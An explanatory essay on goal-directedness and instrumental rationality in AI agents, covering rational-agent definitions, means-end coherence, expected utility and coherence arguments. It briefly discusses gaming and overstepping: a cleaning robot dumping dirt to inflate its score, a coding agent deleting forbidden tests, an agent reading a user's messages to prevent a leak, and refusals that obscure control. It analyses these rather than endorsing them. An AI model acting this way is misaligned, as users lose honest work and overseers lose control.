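# Goal-directedness and instrumental rationality in AI agents: whose goal and whose knowledge

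## Goals, knowledge and rational action: the basic concepts

Instrumental rationality is the choice of suitable means to a given goal, relative to a stated body of knowledge. Someone who sets out at half past eight to catch a train they believe leaves at nine is instrumentally rational, even if the trip itself is a bad idea. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a goal organises a system's behaviour. Both ideas were first used to describe people, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed them because they needed a standard for what a well-built machine should do and a way to predict what it would do.

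When we judge whether a person acted rationally, we usually go by that person's own goal and knowledge. With an AI agent, it is unclear whose goal and whose knowledge to use. The goal could be the one its developer intended, the one a user typed in, or one that training produced in the system without anyone choosing it. The knowledge could be what the system represents, what it could have found out, or simply the facts. The same action can be sensible given one goal or body of knowledge and foolish given another.

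### Agents, policies and goals

An agent is a system that receives inputs and selects actions that affect its environment. It need not have a mind. Course slides from the University of Iowa (2018) list humans, robots and thermostats as agents. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) allow that even a clock counts, though only as a degenerate case with no inputs. They offer the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

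A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent maps inputs to actions. Russell and Norvig picture it as a very long table that pairs each possible percept sequence, meaning everything the agent's sensors have delivered so far, with the action the agent takes in response. In principle, an outsider could fill in the table by feeding the agent every sequence and recording what it does, repeating sequences where the agent randomises. Agents with the same table can still differ inside. For example, one calculator may work out square roots step by step while another looks them up, and nobody could tell them apart by pressing the keys. A learned agent is one whose policy results from training rather than being written by hand.

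A goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, used to select or judge actions. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. For a courier who stops for petrol, a full tank is an instrumental goal, and the courier would skip the stop if the parcel could arrive without it.

A utility function puts numbers on a ranking of outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes that rank higher. The numbers earn their keep when it is uncertain which outcome an action will bring. Expected utility is then the average of the utilities, weighted by probability:

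EU(a) = Σ P(o | a, K) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

Here a is the action, U the utility function and K the body of knowledge that supplies the probabilities. Suppose a traveller values catching a flight at 10 and missing it at 0, and counts a taxi fare as a loss of 3 and a bus fare as a loss of 1. The taxi always arrives in time, so its expected utility is 10 − 3 = 7. If the bus arrives in time with probability 0.9, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and the bus is the better choice. If the probability is 0.6, the bus's expected utility is only 5, and the taxi is better. The formula takes U and K as given, so whoever applies it has to decide whose ranking and whose information to use.

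In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, reward is the numerical signal that the training process uses to change the agent's policy so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Reward is distinct from the agent's goal, though the two are easily confused. The agent may never receive another reward after training, and even if it does, the method does not guarantee that the agent will pursue it.

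A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict the effects of its actions. A navigation program with a road map and typical travel times has a simple world model, whereas the square-root calculator works without one.

### Russell and Norvig's rational agent

For each possible percept sequence, Russell and Norvig write, an ideal rational agent takes whatever action it can expect to do best by its performance measure, given the evidence of its percepts and its built-in knowledge. So what is rational at a given moment depends on four things:

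- the performance measure, which defines success
- what the agent already knows about its environment
- the actions that the agent can perform
- the percept sequence up to that moment

The word "expect" matters in this definition because a rational action can still turn out badly. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic, starts to cross, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off a passing airliner. He was rational to cross, since crossing would nearly always have gone well and he could not have foreseen the door. An agent that could detect falling doors would have been more successful but no more rational. Russell and Norvig define rationality this way partly because nobody can build a machine to the specification "always do what turns out to be right".

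The definition does not excuse an agent that keeps itself ignorant, because gathering information is part of acting rationally. Russell and Norvig give two reasons why a man who crosses a busy road without looking acts irrationally, even though he has no percept of the approaching lorry. Given what he already knows about roads, crossing without looking is too risky, and looking was an available action that would have raised his expected performance.

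Unlike the other three items, the performance measure comes from outside the agent. Russell and Norvig considered asking the agent how satisfied it was with its own performance, but rejected this because some agents could not answer and others would deceive themselves. They settled on a measure "imposed by some authority", meaning the people who observe and evaluate the system. A set of course notes, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, adds that machines have no desires of their own, so the measure is, at least initially, in the mind of the designer or the users. Designers and users do not always want the same thing, so an agent can perform well by one's measure and badly by the other's.

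The agent also does not have to contain the measure. Russell and Norvig's skeleton agent program has a memory, a step that updates it and a step that chooses an action, but no component for a goal. The calculator scores perfectly on accuracy without representing accuracy. So by this definition, a system can be perfectly rational without having a goal of its own in any interesting sense.

An outside measure can also fail to capture what its author wanted. If a floor-cleaning robot is scored by the amount of dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift, a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score very well, as Russell and Norvig point out in a footnote. The owner wanted a clean floor, which is harder to measure. The timing of the measurement matters too, because a score taken after the first hour favours machines that start fast and then idle.

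Guan, in *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, reads the textbook's approach as instrumental rationality applied to machines. That seems right, since the definition takes the measure as given and sets a standard only for the means. Guan adds that, beyond the four items, the evaluator must choose the environments in which to test the agent, the aspects of the agent that count, and the score that is high enough. The choice of environments matters for a learned agent because a policy that does very well in its training conditions may do badly in a room where one thing has changed.

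### Newell's principle of rationality

More than a decade before that textbook, the computer scientist Allen Newell had connected goals and knowledge in a different way in "The Knowledge Level" (1982). Engineers can describe the same computer as electrical circuits, as logic operating on bits, or as a program handling symbols, and each level of description has its own laws. Newell proposed a further level above the program, where the system is an agent that has a body, actions and goals, and that processes knowledge. Its behaviour follows one law, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

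The principle has no notion of a best action, so if two actions both lead to the goal, both are acceptable. Newell adds a rule that an agent with several goals prefers actions that serve them together, so a general goal of saving effort can narrow many acceptable actions to one. He also allows for preferences among goals and for calculations of expected value when outcomes are uncertain. But he denies that any extension of the principle will always settle what an agent does. His example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a rival, and signals to her lover which one to open. An observer who knew everything the princess knew still could not deduce her signal, because her goals conflict and nothing in her knowledge ranks them.

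One could close the gap by assuming, as utility theory does, that she has preferences over every combination of circumstances. Newell thought this gives up the project, because such preferences dictate each choice directly and the agent's knowledge of how actions lead to goals no longer explains anything. His objection still applies, because if a ranking of outcomes can be tailored to fit any behaviour, we learn little from finding one that fits.

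Newell's own account has a related weakness in how it defines knowledge. He defines it as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent such that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. If the agent passes over an action that would have reached its goal, the observer can conclude that it did not know about the action or had some other goal, so the behaviour does not count against the principle. Newell partly answers this by arguing that an agent's goals are fairly stable, so its past behaviour constrains what an observer may ascribe today, and that the relevant knowledge is mostly about surroundings the observer can also inspect. He also concedes that the knowledge level is an approximation, often a poor one, because it assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, and no real agent draws all those conclusions.

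Russell and Norvig's textbook definition sets a standard that an agent can fall short of. Newell's principle is a law for predicting behaviour, so if an agent does not behave as predicted, the description of the agent has failed. Newell also places goals inside the agent, where an observer has to infer them, whereas the performance measure in the textbook definition belongs to whoever judges the agent.

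### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had reached a similar idea by asking how an observer predicts a complicated system. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers someone playing against a chess computer. The player could try to predict its next move from the physical state of its circuits (the physical stance), or from its program, assuming that it runs as designed (the design stance). Neither is feasible in practice against a good chess computer, so the player expects whichever move would be most rational given the goals of chess, the rules and the information the machine has. This is the intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the procedure. The observer decides to treat the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and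 want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Dennett also answers the objection that this strategy works on anything, even a lectern, which can be predicted to stay put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. He replies that the stance gains nothing here, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do, whereas with people, animals and chess computers it often yields predictions that no other practical method can. He holds that anyone is free to adopt the stance, but that whether its predictions come true is an objective matter.

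### Three questions about an action

People tend to mix up three questions when they call a system a "rational agent": whether the system is directed at a goal, whether its action is a good means to that goal, and whether the goal is a good one.

A system can do the right thing without pursuing a goal. A clock moves its hands correctly, but few people would say it is trying to tell the time. Guan mentions a homeowner who gets rich because neighbourhood prices rise, without foreseeing the rise or choosing any means to profit from it. It is just as common for an agent to pursue a goal and do the wrong thing. A beginner at chess who leaves the queen undefended is plainly trying to win but chooses a poor move. The dirt-dumping cleaner chooses its means very well, but it was built to maximise the wrong thing.

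Confusing a system's goals with its knowledge or skill leads to bad inferences. A system that acts foolishly may still have a goal but lack the information or skill to achieve it. Assuming that a highly competent system is competent at what its owners wanted is the opposite mistake, and probably the more dangerous one.

It can be hard to tell how much of a behaviour is goal-directed and how much is a fixed routine until conditions change. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. The beetle seems intent on closing the nest, but if the ball is taken away on the journey, it still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance.

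### A robot with a parcel

A warehouse robot must take a parcel to a desk as quickly as possible, using one of two routes. Route A takes 40 seconds if it is open and 140 seconds if it is blocked. Route B always takes 60 seconds. Based on the robot's map, the probability that route A is open is 0.9. A notice that the robot has not read would lower that probability to 0.3 if the robot read it. Route A is in fact blocked. Which route is the better means depends on whether we judge the robot by its map, by the map and the notice together, or by whether route A is actually open.

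It is also hard to tell which destination the robot is aiming for, because it is a learned agent and the desk stood beside a green lamp throughout its training. A policy that steers for the desk and a policy that steers for the lamp would have behaved identically on every training run. Someone has now moved the lamp but not the desk, so the two policies would take the parcel to different places.

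## What instrumental rationality requires

Suppose someone decides to give up smoking but buys as many cigarettes as before and spends their evenings with other smokers. They are failing at something, whether or not the decision was wise. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, uses this as an example of instrumental irrationality. Few people would dispute the verdict, but the rule behind it is hard to state exactly. Philosophers call a goal an "end", and the obvious version of the rule is "if you have an end, you ought to take the means to it". But this implies that people with wicked ends ought to take wicked means.

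### The means-end requirement

The standard rule is that if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary to it, you should intend the means. *Instrumental Rationality* (Niko Kolodny and John Brunero, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) explains three limits the rule needs to avoid counting sensible people as irrational. First, it can cover only necessary means, because someone who intends to go to Alaska is not irrational for refusing to fly if they plan to go by sea. Second, intending the means must be necessary, not just the means itself. A dentist who knows that pulling a tooth will hurt need not intend the pain, since the tooth will come out even if she doesn't, but she does have to intend to use her instruments. Third, it must be necessary to intend the means now. A new doctoral student cannot graduate without filing some final paperwork, but may reasonably have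 no intention about it yet.

A person is instrumentally incoherent if, at a single time, they intend an end, believe they will achieve it only if they now intend a certain means, and do not intend that means. Kolodny and Brunero report considerable agreement that such a person violates some requirement. Philosophers disagree about what the requirement is and whether anyone ought to comply with it.

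An observer can charge someone with instrumental irrationality while knowing very little about their situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes someone who intends to go to medical school, believes that this requires taking the entrance exam, and does not intend to take it. We can see that this combination is defective without knowing the person's chances, the costs or whether they would enjoy being a doctor, which we would need to know to judge the plan itself. Philosophers call consistency among attitudes structural rationality, and contrast it with substantive rationality, which means responding well to the reasons one has.

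An observer can often describe an AI agent's situation easily, but a charge of instrumental irrationality depends on what the agent intends and believes, which nobody can simply look up in a learned agent. Sergio Tenenbaum's theory may suit machines better because it applies the requirement to what an agent is intentionally doing and covers means that are helpful but not necessary. An observer using it would still have to work out what the agent is trying to do. Brunero replies in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence* that a theory built on action is too narrow.

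### Taking the means or dropping the end

The means-end requirement has two readings, which differ in how much of the sentence the word "requires" governs:

- Narrow scope: if you intend E and believe that E requires you to intend M, then *rationality requires* that you intend M.
- Wide scope: *rationality requires* that, if you intend E and believe that E requires you to intend M, you intend M.

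Worsnip (2015) explains in *Narrow-scoping for wide-scopers* that a wide-scope requirement is a requirement to make a whole conditional true, so you can satisfy it by making the "then" part true or the "if" part false. On the narrow reading, once you intend the end and have the relevant belief about the means, you can comply only by intending the means.

Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to intend the killing. If people ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend a murder just because he intends to stay in power. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, since an attitude that nobody should have had ends up justifying further ones. John Broome, whose work from 1999 onwards started much of the current debate, avoids it by giving the requirement wide scope.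 On his reading, the ruler must not hold the first intention and the belief without also intending the killing, but he can comply by giving up his intention to stay in power.

The choice between the narrow and wide readings affects how we judge AI agents. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent works out that it can do so only by deleting the failing tests, which the user has forbidden. On the narrow reading, the agent is irrational if it keeps the goal but does not delete the tests. On the wide reading, it can remain coherent by abandoning the task and reporting back. An agent's failure to reach its goal is therefore not, on its own, evidence that it reasons badly about means.

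Kolodny and others object that the wide reading treats every way out of incoherence as equally good. If the ruler talks himself out of the belief that the killing is necessary, with no new evidence, he complies just as well as if he gives up power, though he seems less rational. Brunero has argued that such asymmetries do not refute the wide reading. That seems correct, because other requirements can explain them. A ruler who drops a well-supported belief for convenience violates the requirement that beliefs follow the evidence, whether or not his means fit his ends.

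A harder case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* credits to Kieran Setiya among others, is an end that the agent cannot give up. If the ruler can change neither his intention nor his belief, he can comply only by intending to kill. Now add the plausible principle that someone who ought to do a thing also ought to do whatever is necessary for it. The wide reading then tells him to intend the murder after all. The case may sound far-fetched for people, but a program whose developer has fixed its goal in code could be in just this position. (Agents that can change their own final goals come up in the section on whose goal an action is judged by.)

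Michael Bratman answers that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves. On his view, someone who cannot revise an end does not govern himself with respect to that end, so he has no such reason to be coherent about it. Brunero replies with the case of a person who does not know that they cannot revise the end. If this person reflects carefully and decides to take the means, they do seem to govern themselves, so they have reason to be coherent after all, and the unwelcome result still follows.

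Kolodny himself goes further and denies that there are any requirements of coherence as such. He thinks there are only reasons for and against particular attitudes, and that a person who responds correctly to those reasons will generally turn out coherent. The usual counterexample is an end that is merely permissible. Suppose you may go to the supermarket or stay at home, and you know that going means getting on your bike. Your reasons support that belief and permit both intending the trip and not intending to get on the bike, yet the combination is incoherent. Kolodny answers that adopting the intention can change your reasons, so that getting on the bike is no longer optional. Benjamin Kiesewetter answers that holding on to intentions you will not carry out tends to waste resources. Both accept that the combination is a fault and disagree only about why. The wide reading seems the better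 choice for judging an AI agent, since it identifies the fault without requiring the agent to do whatever is necessary for its goal.

### Whether instrumental rationality is a myth

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, begins with two thoughts that are in tension. A would-be murderer cannot give himself a reason to poison someone just by making the killing his goal. But if he fails to take the means to that goal, he is irrational in the same way as a person who fails to take the means to decent ends, even though his failure may be fortunate.

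Raz's solution is to separate reasons for means from people's ends. If you have an undefeated reason to do something, meaning one that competing reasons do not defeat, then you have a reason to follow one of the plans that would make it possible, whether or not it is among your ends. He calls this the facilitative principle. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career, so feeding her two-year-old child is not one of her ends. She still has a reason to feed the child, and it would make no sense to deny that she also has a reason to buy the food. The reason for a means also depends on whether the means will work. If you have reason to visit your grandmother on Easter Island today but a strike has stopped the flights, you have no reason to buy a ticket.

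Raz does not deny that people go wrong when they neglect the means to their ends, and he accepts that ends affect what it is rational to do. But he rejects the idea that ends create reasons, and that instrumental rationality is a separate and more basic kind of rationality on which the rest depends. On this view, a developer who builds a program with the goal of defrauding pensioners has not given anyone, including the program, a reason to commit fraud. We can still say that one fraudulent move is better chosen than another given the goal, but we are then assessing skill, not recommending the move.

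Raz also argues against combining the wide reading with the claim that we have reason to be coherent. He thinks that if you have a reason to bring about "P or Q", you have a reason to bring about P and a reason to bring about Q, because either would satisfy it. So a reason to avoid the ruler's incoherent combination is also some reason to intend the murder. Broome objects that this principle implies too much. Someone with a reason to relieve their hunger could do so by eating a sandwich or by killing themselves, but they surely have no reason to kill themselves. Raz accepts that they do have such a reason, and says this sounds odd because other reasons outweigh it so heavily that nobody would bother to mention it. But as Mark Schroeder pointed out, a defender of coherence can also say that the ruler has a reason to intend the murder, but a negligible one. Raz's argument then no longer counts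 against coherence.

Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, goes further and argues that we "can and should live without" instrumental rationality. Raz's objections, Sylvan says, turned out to be special cases of a general worry about coherence, so most philosophers stopped seeing a particular problem with means and ends. Sylvan still sees one, while accepting that rationality has a structure that reasons alone do not explain. On Sylvan's view, much of the reasoning philosophers call instrumental was never instrumental. Suppose you intend to respect a housemate's privacy, and so decide to knock and wait for an answer. Knocking is itself a way of respecting their privacy on that occasion, rather than a tool for bringing about a state in which you have respected it. Sylvan replaces "in order to", which links an action to a result, with "for the sake of", which links it to a value.

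Part of this dispute is about the word "means". Kolodny and Brunero use it for anything that helps bring about an end, including parts of the end, so playing one measure is a means to playing the sonata, and knocking is a means too. Some cases, such as the courier who stops for petrol, look instrumental on any usage. Still, Sylvan's distinction matters for the design of machines. An agent that treats privacy as a result to promote might read one user's messages to prevent a leak that would expose ten others. An agent that respects privacy would leave the messages alone, and this would not be a miscalculation.

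### Agents that assess their ends

The means-end requirement, like Russell and Norvig's definition of a rational agent, does not require the end to be good. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a gap. Kolodny and Brunero describe a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a button would do it. On a desire-based theory of reasons, he ought to intend to press the button, while on a value-based theory he presumably ought not to, even though the intention fits his desire.

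Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, argue that AI researchers adopted too narrow a picture of rational agency, as many economists, psychologists and legal theorists had before them. They start from Stuart Russell's own later criticism of what he calls the standard model, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Russell compares the result to King Midas, because people rarely specify what they want precisely enough to avoid harm. He proposes machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine has an incentive to ask for guidance and to let people switch it off.

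Wright and Sparks welcome the change but think Russell should have gone further. People sometimes want things that are pointless or bad, and a machine that served those wishes efficiently would still count as intelligent by Russell's standard. Wright and Sparks want machines that also assess whether there is good reason to adopt an end. They add that this would explain what Russell's uncertainty is for, since an agent that reflects on its ends has a reason to be unsure of them. They do not claim that machines could have the kind of freedom Kant thought morality requires.

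This is not very persuasive as a claim about the meaning of "intelligent", because we need a word for skill in choosing means, especially to describe a machine that is dangerous because it pursues a bad end well. It is more interesting as a proposal for design, but it makes control harder. When an assistant refuses a request, the user can't easily tell from its behaviour whether the end is bad or the assistant's judgement of ends is faulty.

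### From necessary means to expected utility

In most choices, several means would achieve the end, so none is necessary, and each has drawbacks and some chance of failure. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined a Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor asks to review a book. He ought to write the review, and he cannot do so without accepting the invitation, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write it. Many people conclude that he ought to decline, even though accepting is a necessary means to something he ought to do. His colleague Professor Dispatch gets the same invitation but would write the review if she accepted, so she ought to accept.

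The expected-utility formula from the previous section is easy to apply to the two professors. Suppose that a finished review is worth 10, that accepting and not delivering is worth −5, and that declining is worth 6 because the editor will find someone else. If Procrastinate delivers with probability 0.2, the expected utility of accepting is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2, so he should decline. If Dispatch delivers with probability 0.9, her expected utility of accepting is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5, so she should accept.

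Another advantage of the formula is that an agent can use it to assess a plan by its whole outcome. Kolodny and Brunero cite Ryan Millsap's example of Kenny, who has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf would certainly give him a loaf, but it would use up all the flour. A rule that passes reasons from ends to means one step at a time can lead an agent to choose the giant loaf, but an agent that compares complete outcomes sees that there would be no cake.

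But why should an agent weigh utilities by probability, instead of, say, choosing the action with the least bad worst case? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in the 1940s. They considered preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes, and proposed conditions on those preferences that usually appear today as four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
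- Transitivity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there is some mixture of X and Z that it finds exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the lottery is identical.

They proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The utilities are derived from the agent's preferences. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If a traveller is indifferent between taking the bus for certain and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of a taxi (the best outcome) and a 0.3 chance of a long walk (the worst), the bus has a utility of 0.7. By independence, we can replace the bus with that lottery wherever the bus appears, and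 do the same for every other intermediate outcome. Any lottery then reduces to a single probability of getting the best outcome rather than the worst. That probability is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery for which it is higher.

An agent that satisfies the axioms already maximises the expected value of some utility function, and no such function exists for an agent that violates them. The theorem therefore does not give the agent a quantity to pursue, and it does not determine which outcomes the agent should prefer.

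### The money pump

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent that violates them can end up worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, each strongly enough to pay 1 for the swap. It starts with tea. It pays a trader 1 to swap the tea for cocoa, another 1 to swap the cocoa for coffee, and another 1 to swap the coffee for tea. The agent now has the tea it started with and is 3 poorer. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. This is called a money pump, and it works because the agent's preferences violate transitivity.

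The pump works only if the agent considers each offer separately. Suppose the agent knows that exactly these three offers are coming. It can foresee that if it holds coffee, it will pay to get back to tea. So when it holds cocoa, it knows that accepting coffee means paying twice more and ending up with tea. It prefers cocoa to tea, so it refuses. It pays 1 at the start and loses nothing further, though its preferences are still cyclic. The pump also depends on the assumption that the agent cares about the money and gets nothing out of the trading itself.

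### Whether consistent choice shows a goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, used arguments of this kind, called coherence arguments, to predict that very capable agents would look coherent to us. He reasoned that sufficiently strong optimisation should already have removed any exploitable inconsistency that humans could spot in an AI agent in advance. Many readers went further and inferred that such agents would maximise expected utility, and would therefore relentlessly pursue some goal.

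Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, blocked that further step with a simple construction. Take any behaviour at all, and define a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that history of actions and 0 to every other. The behaviour maximises it. If we know the agent's whole policy, we can do the same step by step:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Here h is everything that has happened so far. Over a hundred steps, a policy with no randomness scores 100, and one that departs from it on a single step scores 99. (If some actions can end the run early, another policy might score more by lasting longer. Giving 0 for every step after the first departure fixes this.) A robot that twitches because someone has wired its motors to a random number generator also counts as a perfect maximiser of a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches at those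 moments. So does the agent in the money pump, if we say that it wanted to go round in a circle and was willing to pay 3 to do so. Newell's complaint about preferences tailored to fit each choice applies fully here.

Shah's construction shows that if utility functions may range over whole histories, any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility. Saying that an agent maximises expected utility therefore cannot imply that it is goal-directed in any sense that some systems lack. The construction does not show that advanced AI will lack goals. Shah himself thinks that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but he bases this on what people want and how they build things, not on the theorem.

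An obvious way to rule out such contrived utility functions is to let the agent value only states of the world, meaning snapshots at a single moment. Richard Ngo examined this option in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). In his example, an agent travels from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying $50 for each leg. A preference for round trips explains this behaviour if the agent can value whole histories, but if it can value only states, it seems to have spent $150 to end up where it began.

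Ngo argues that the restriction to states needs a separate justification, because no coherence theorem requires it. The restriction also excludes some sensible goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years, and we might not be able to tell from the final state of the world whether that happened. Ngo adds that rules of conduct, which almost everyone follows to some extent, are also more about how events unfold than about how they end.

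The restriction also fails in its purpose, because the traveller never returns to exactly the same state. She is slightly older and remembers the journey. We ignore such differences when we call her inconsistent, but the axioms allow an agent to care about them enormously. We can call its behaviour incoherent only if we assume that it distinguishes between states roughly as we do. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is no use for predicting real behaviour, and that it is better to talk about goal-directedness and admit that the notion is subjective. He later added a note saying that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence but stood by the overall argument.

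Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence excludes no behaviour, and she repeats this in a later summary for AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* But she thinks this concession settles much less than people suppose, because coherence can still make some behaviour more likely. She adds that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it really has, not on ones an observer could invent to make its behaviour look coherent. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are happy where they are, while the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to drive off eventually.

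Her example closer to AI is an assistant program that arranges a gym membership for its user. It offers to buy one at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then gets $1 off by agreeing to evenings only. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes the upgrade was for. If the program has internal preferences for a gym membership, for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money that it cares about, even though an observer could say that it likes this exact sequence of deals. The program and its makers would then both have an incentive to correct this, and a rival program that does not waste money would have an advantage over it.

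Grace expects such corrections to favour goal-directedness. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start caring about one particular sequence of trades. It then undermines its own efforts less often, and so has more effect in whatever direction it was already pushing. She offers these as plausible hypotheses, not results, and says that nobody knows how strong the force is. Humans have been subject to it for a very long time, yet many still violate independence in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. The force may not apply directly to a system that has nothing like preferences inside it.

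In the LessWrong discussion of Grace's essay, Ngo objected that she had not said what these internal preferences are. Her footnote describes them as a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a fact about behaviour. Ngo compared expected utility with the health points of a character in a computer game. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die of too much damage, but nobody should design an artificial liver to maximise health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a proof that doctors should rank their patients by such points would still be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Both may be right, since a concept can be good for ranking choices and useless for describing the mechanism that makes them. But Grace's argument needs a description of that mechanism, because without a way to identify an agent's preferences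 independently of its behaviour, nobody can tell a system with conflicting preferences from one with strange preferences.

Shah's disagreement with Grace turned out to be smaller than it first seemed. He had meant to attack the inference from "this system is intelligent" to "this system cares about something". He agreed that if a system does care about something reasonably simple, coherence arguments can explain why it would come to pursue that thing more consistently. So the pressure Grace describes, where it exists, strengthens goals the system already has. She agreed that it probably doesn't affect a system with no goals.

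Training is probably the best reason to expect trained agents to act as if they had goals concerning outcomes. Reinforcement learning often scores an agent on the results of its actions, and an agent that goes round in circles or gives money away will score badly. A policy that valued circular trades for their own sake is possible in theory, but such training would probably eliminate it. This argument depends on how developers train and score their systems, not on the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. If no training task exposes a particular inconsistency, nothing in the training pushes the agent to lose it. How consistent the preferences of today's language models are is an empirical question, discussed in the section on which goals trained systems have.

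## Whose knowledge an action is judged by

Anyone who applies the expected-utility formula has to choose a body of knowledge, K, to supply the probabilities. For the warehouse robot with the parcel there are three obvious choices, and each gives a different standard of judgement:

- The belief-relative standard judges an action by what the agent believes, including how confident it is.
- The evidence-relative standard judges it by what the agent's available evidence supports, whether or not the agent has taken that evidence in.
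- The fact-relative standard judges it by how things are.

The terms come from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who used them in *On What Matters* to separate several senses of the word "wrong".

### The robot's route

Route A takes 40 seconds if it is open and 140 if it is blocked. If p is the probability that it is open, its average time in seconds is

40p + 140(1 − p) = 140 − 100p

Route B always takes 60 seconds, so A is the better choice only if p is above 0.8.

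| Standard | Probability that A is open | Average time by A | Time by B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-relative (the map) | 0.9 | 50 | 60 | A |
| Evidence-relative (the map and the notice) | 0.3 | 110 | 60 | B |
| Fact-relative (A is blocked) | 0 | 140 | 60 | B |

A robot that takes A acts rationally given its map, but arrives 80 seconds later than it would have by B. Here the evidence and the facts both favour B, but they can differ. If A had been open despite the notice, the robot would have arrived in 40 seconds. Its choice would then have been right given its beliefs and the facts, but wrong given its evidence.

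The middle row assumes that the notice was available to the robot. In *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, Kiesewetter (2011) suggests that a person's available evidence is what they would take into account if they used their rational capacities properly. If the notice hangs in front of the robot's camera and the robot can read, the notice seems to count as available evidence. If the robot has no camera, the notice is not available to it, and the evidence-relative verdict is A again.

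In some intermediate cases, the robot could read the notice by making a detour. Suppose a check would show for certain whether A is open. By the map's figures, the robot would then take A nine times in ten and B otherwise, averaging 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42 seconds instead of 50. It should therefore spend at most 8 seconds on the check, and less on a notice that leaves some doubt. A robot that skips a 20-second detour to read the notice acts sensibly, even though the notice would have changed its route.

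### A choice that is certainly not the best

A case from Frank Jackson shows what is wrong with treating the facts as the real standard for judging an action, and beliefs and evidence as only our best guesses at what that standard requires. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint and has three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot find out which is which.

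She should give drug A, even though she knows it isn't the best drug given all the facts. One of B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but she doesn't know which is which. If a cure is worth 10, relief 8 and death −1,000, drug A has an expected utility of about 8, while B and C each have 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495.

Objectivist philosophers hold that what we ought to do depends on all the facts. They can reply that Jill ought to give the curative drug, whichever it is, but that nobody should blame her for giving A. Kiesewetter objects that this leaves Jill with no way to reach the only responsible decision, which is to give A. She can't give A because she believes she ought to, since she knows that, given all the facts, she ought to give a different drug. The view even seems to misguide her, because she has to withhold A to give the best drug. A doctor who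 accepted the view and intended to do what she thought she ought to do would have to rule out A and run a 50 per cent risk of killing a patient who has a rash.

The robot could face the same kind of choice. Suppose one of two fast routes were blocked and the robot's map did not show which. Trying either would take 90 seconds on average, so the robot should take route B, which takes 60 seconds, even though it knows that B is not the fastest route.

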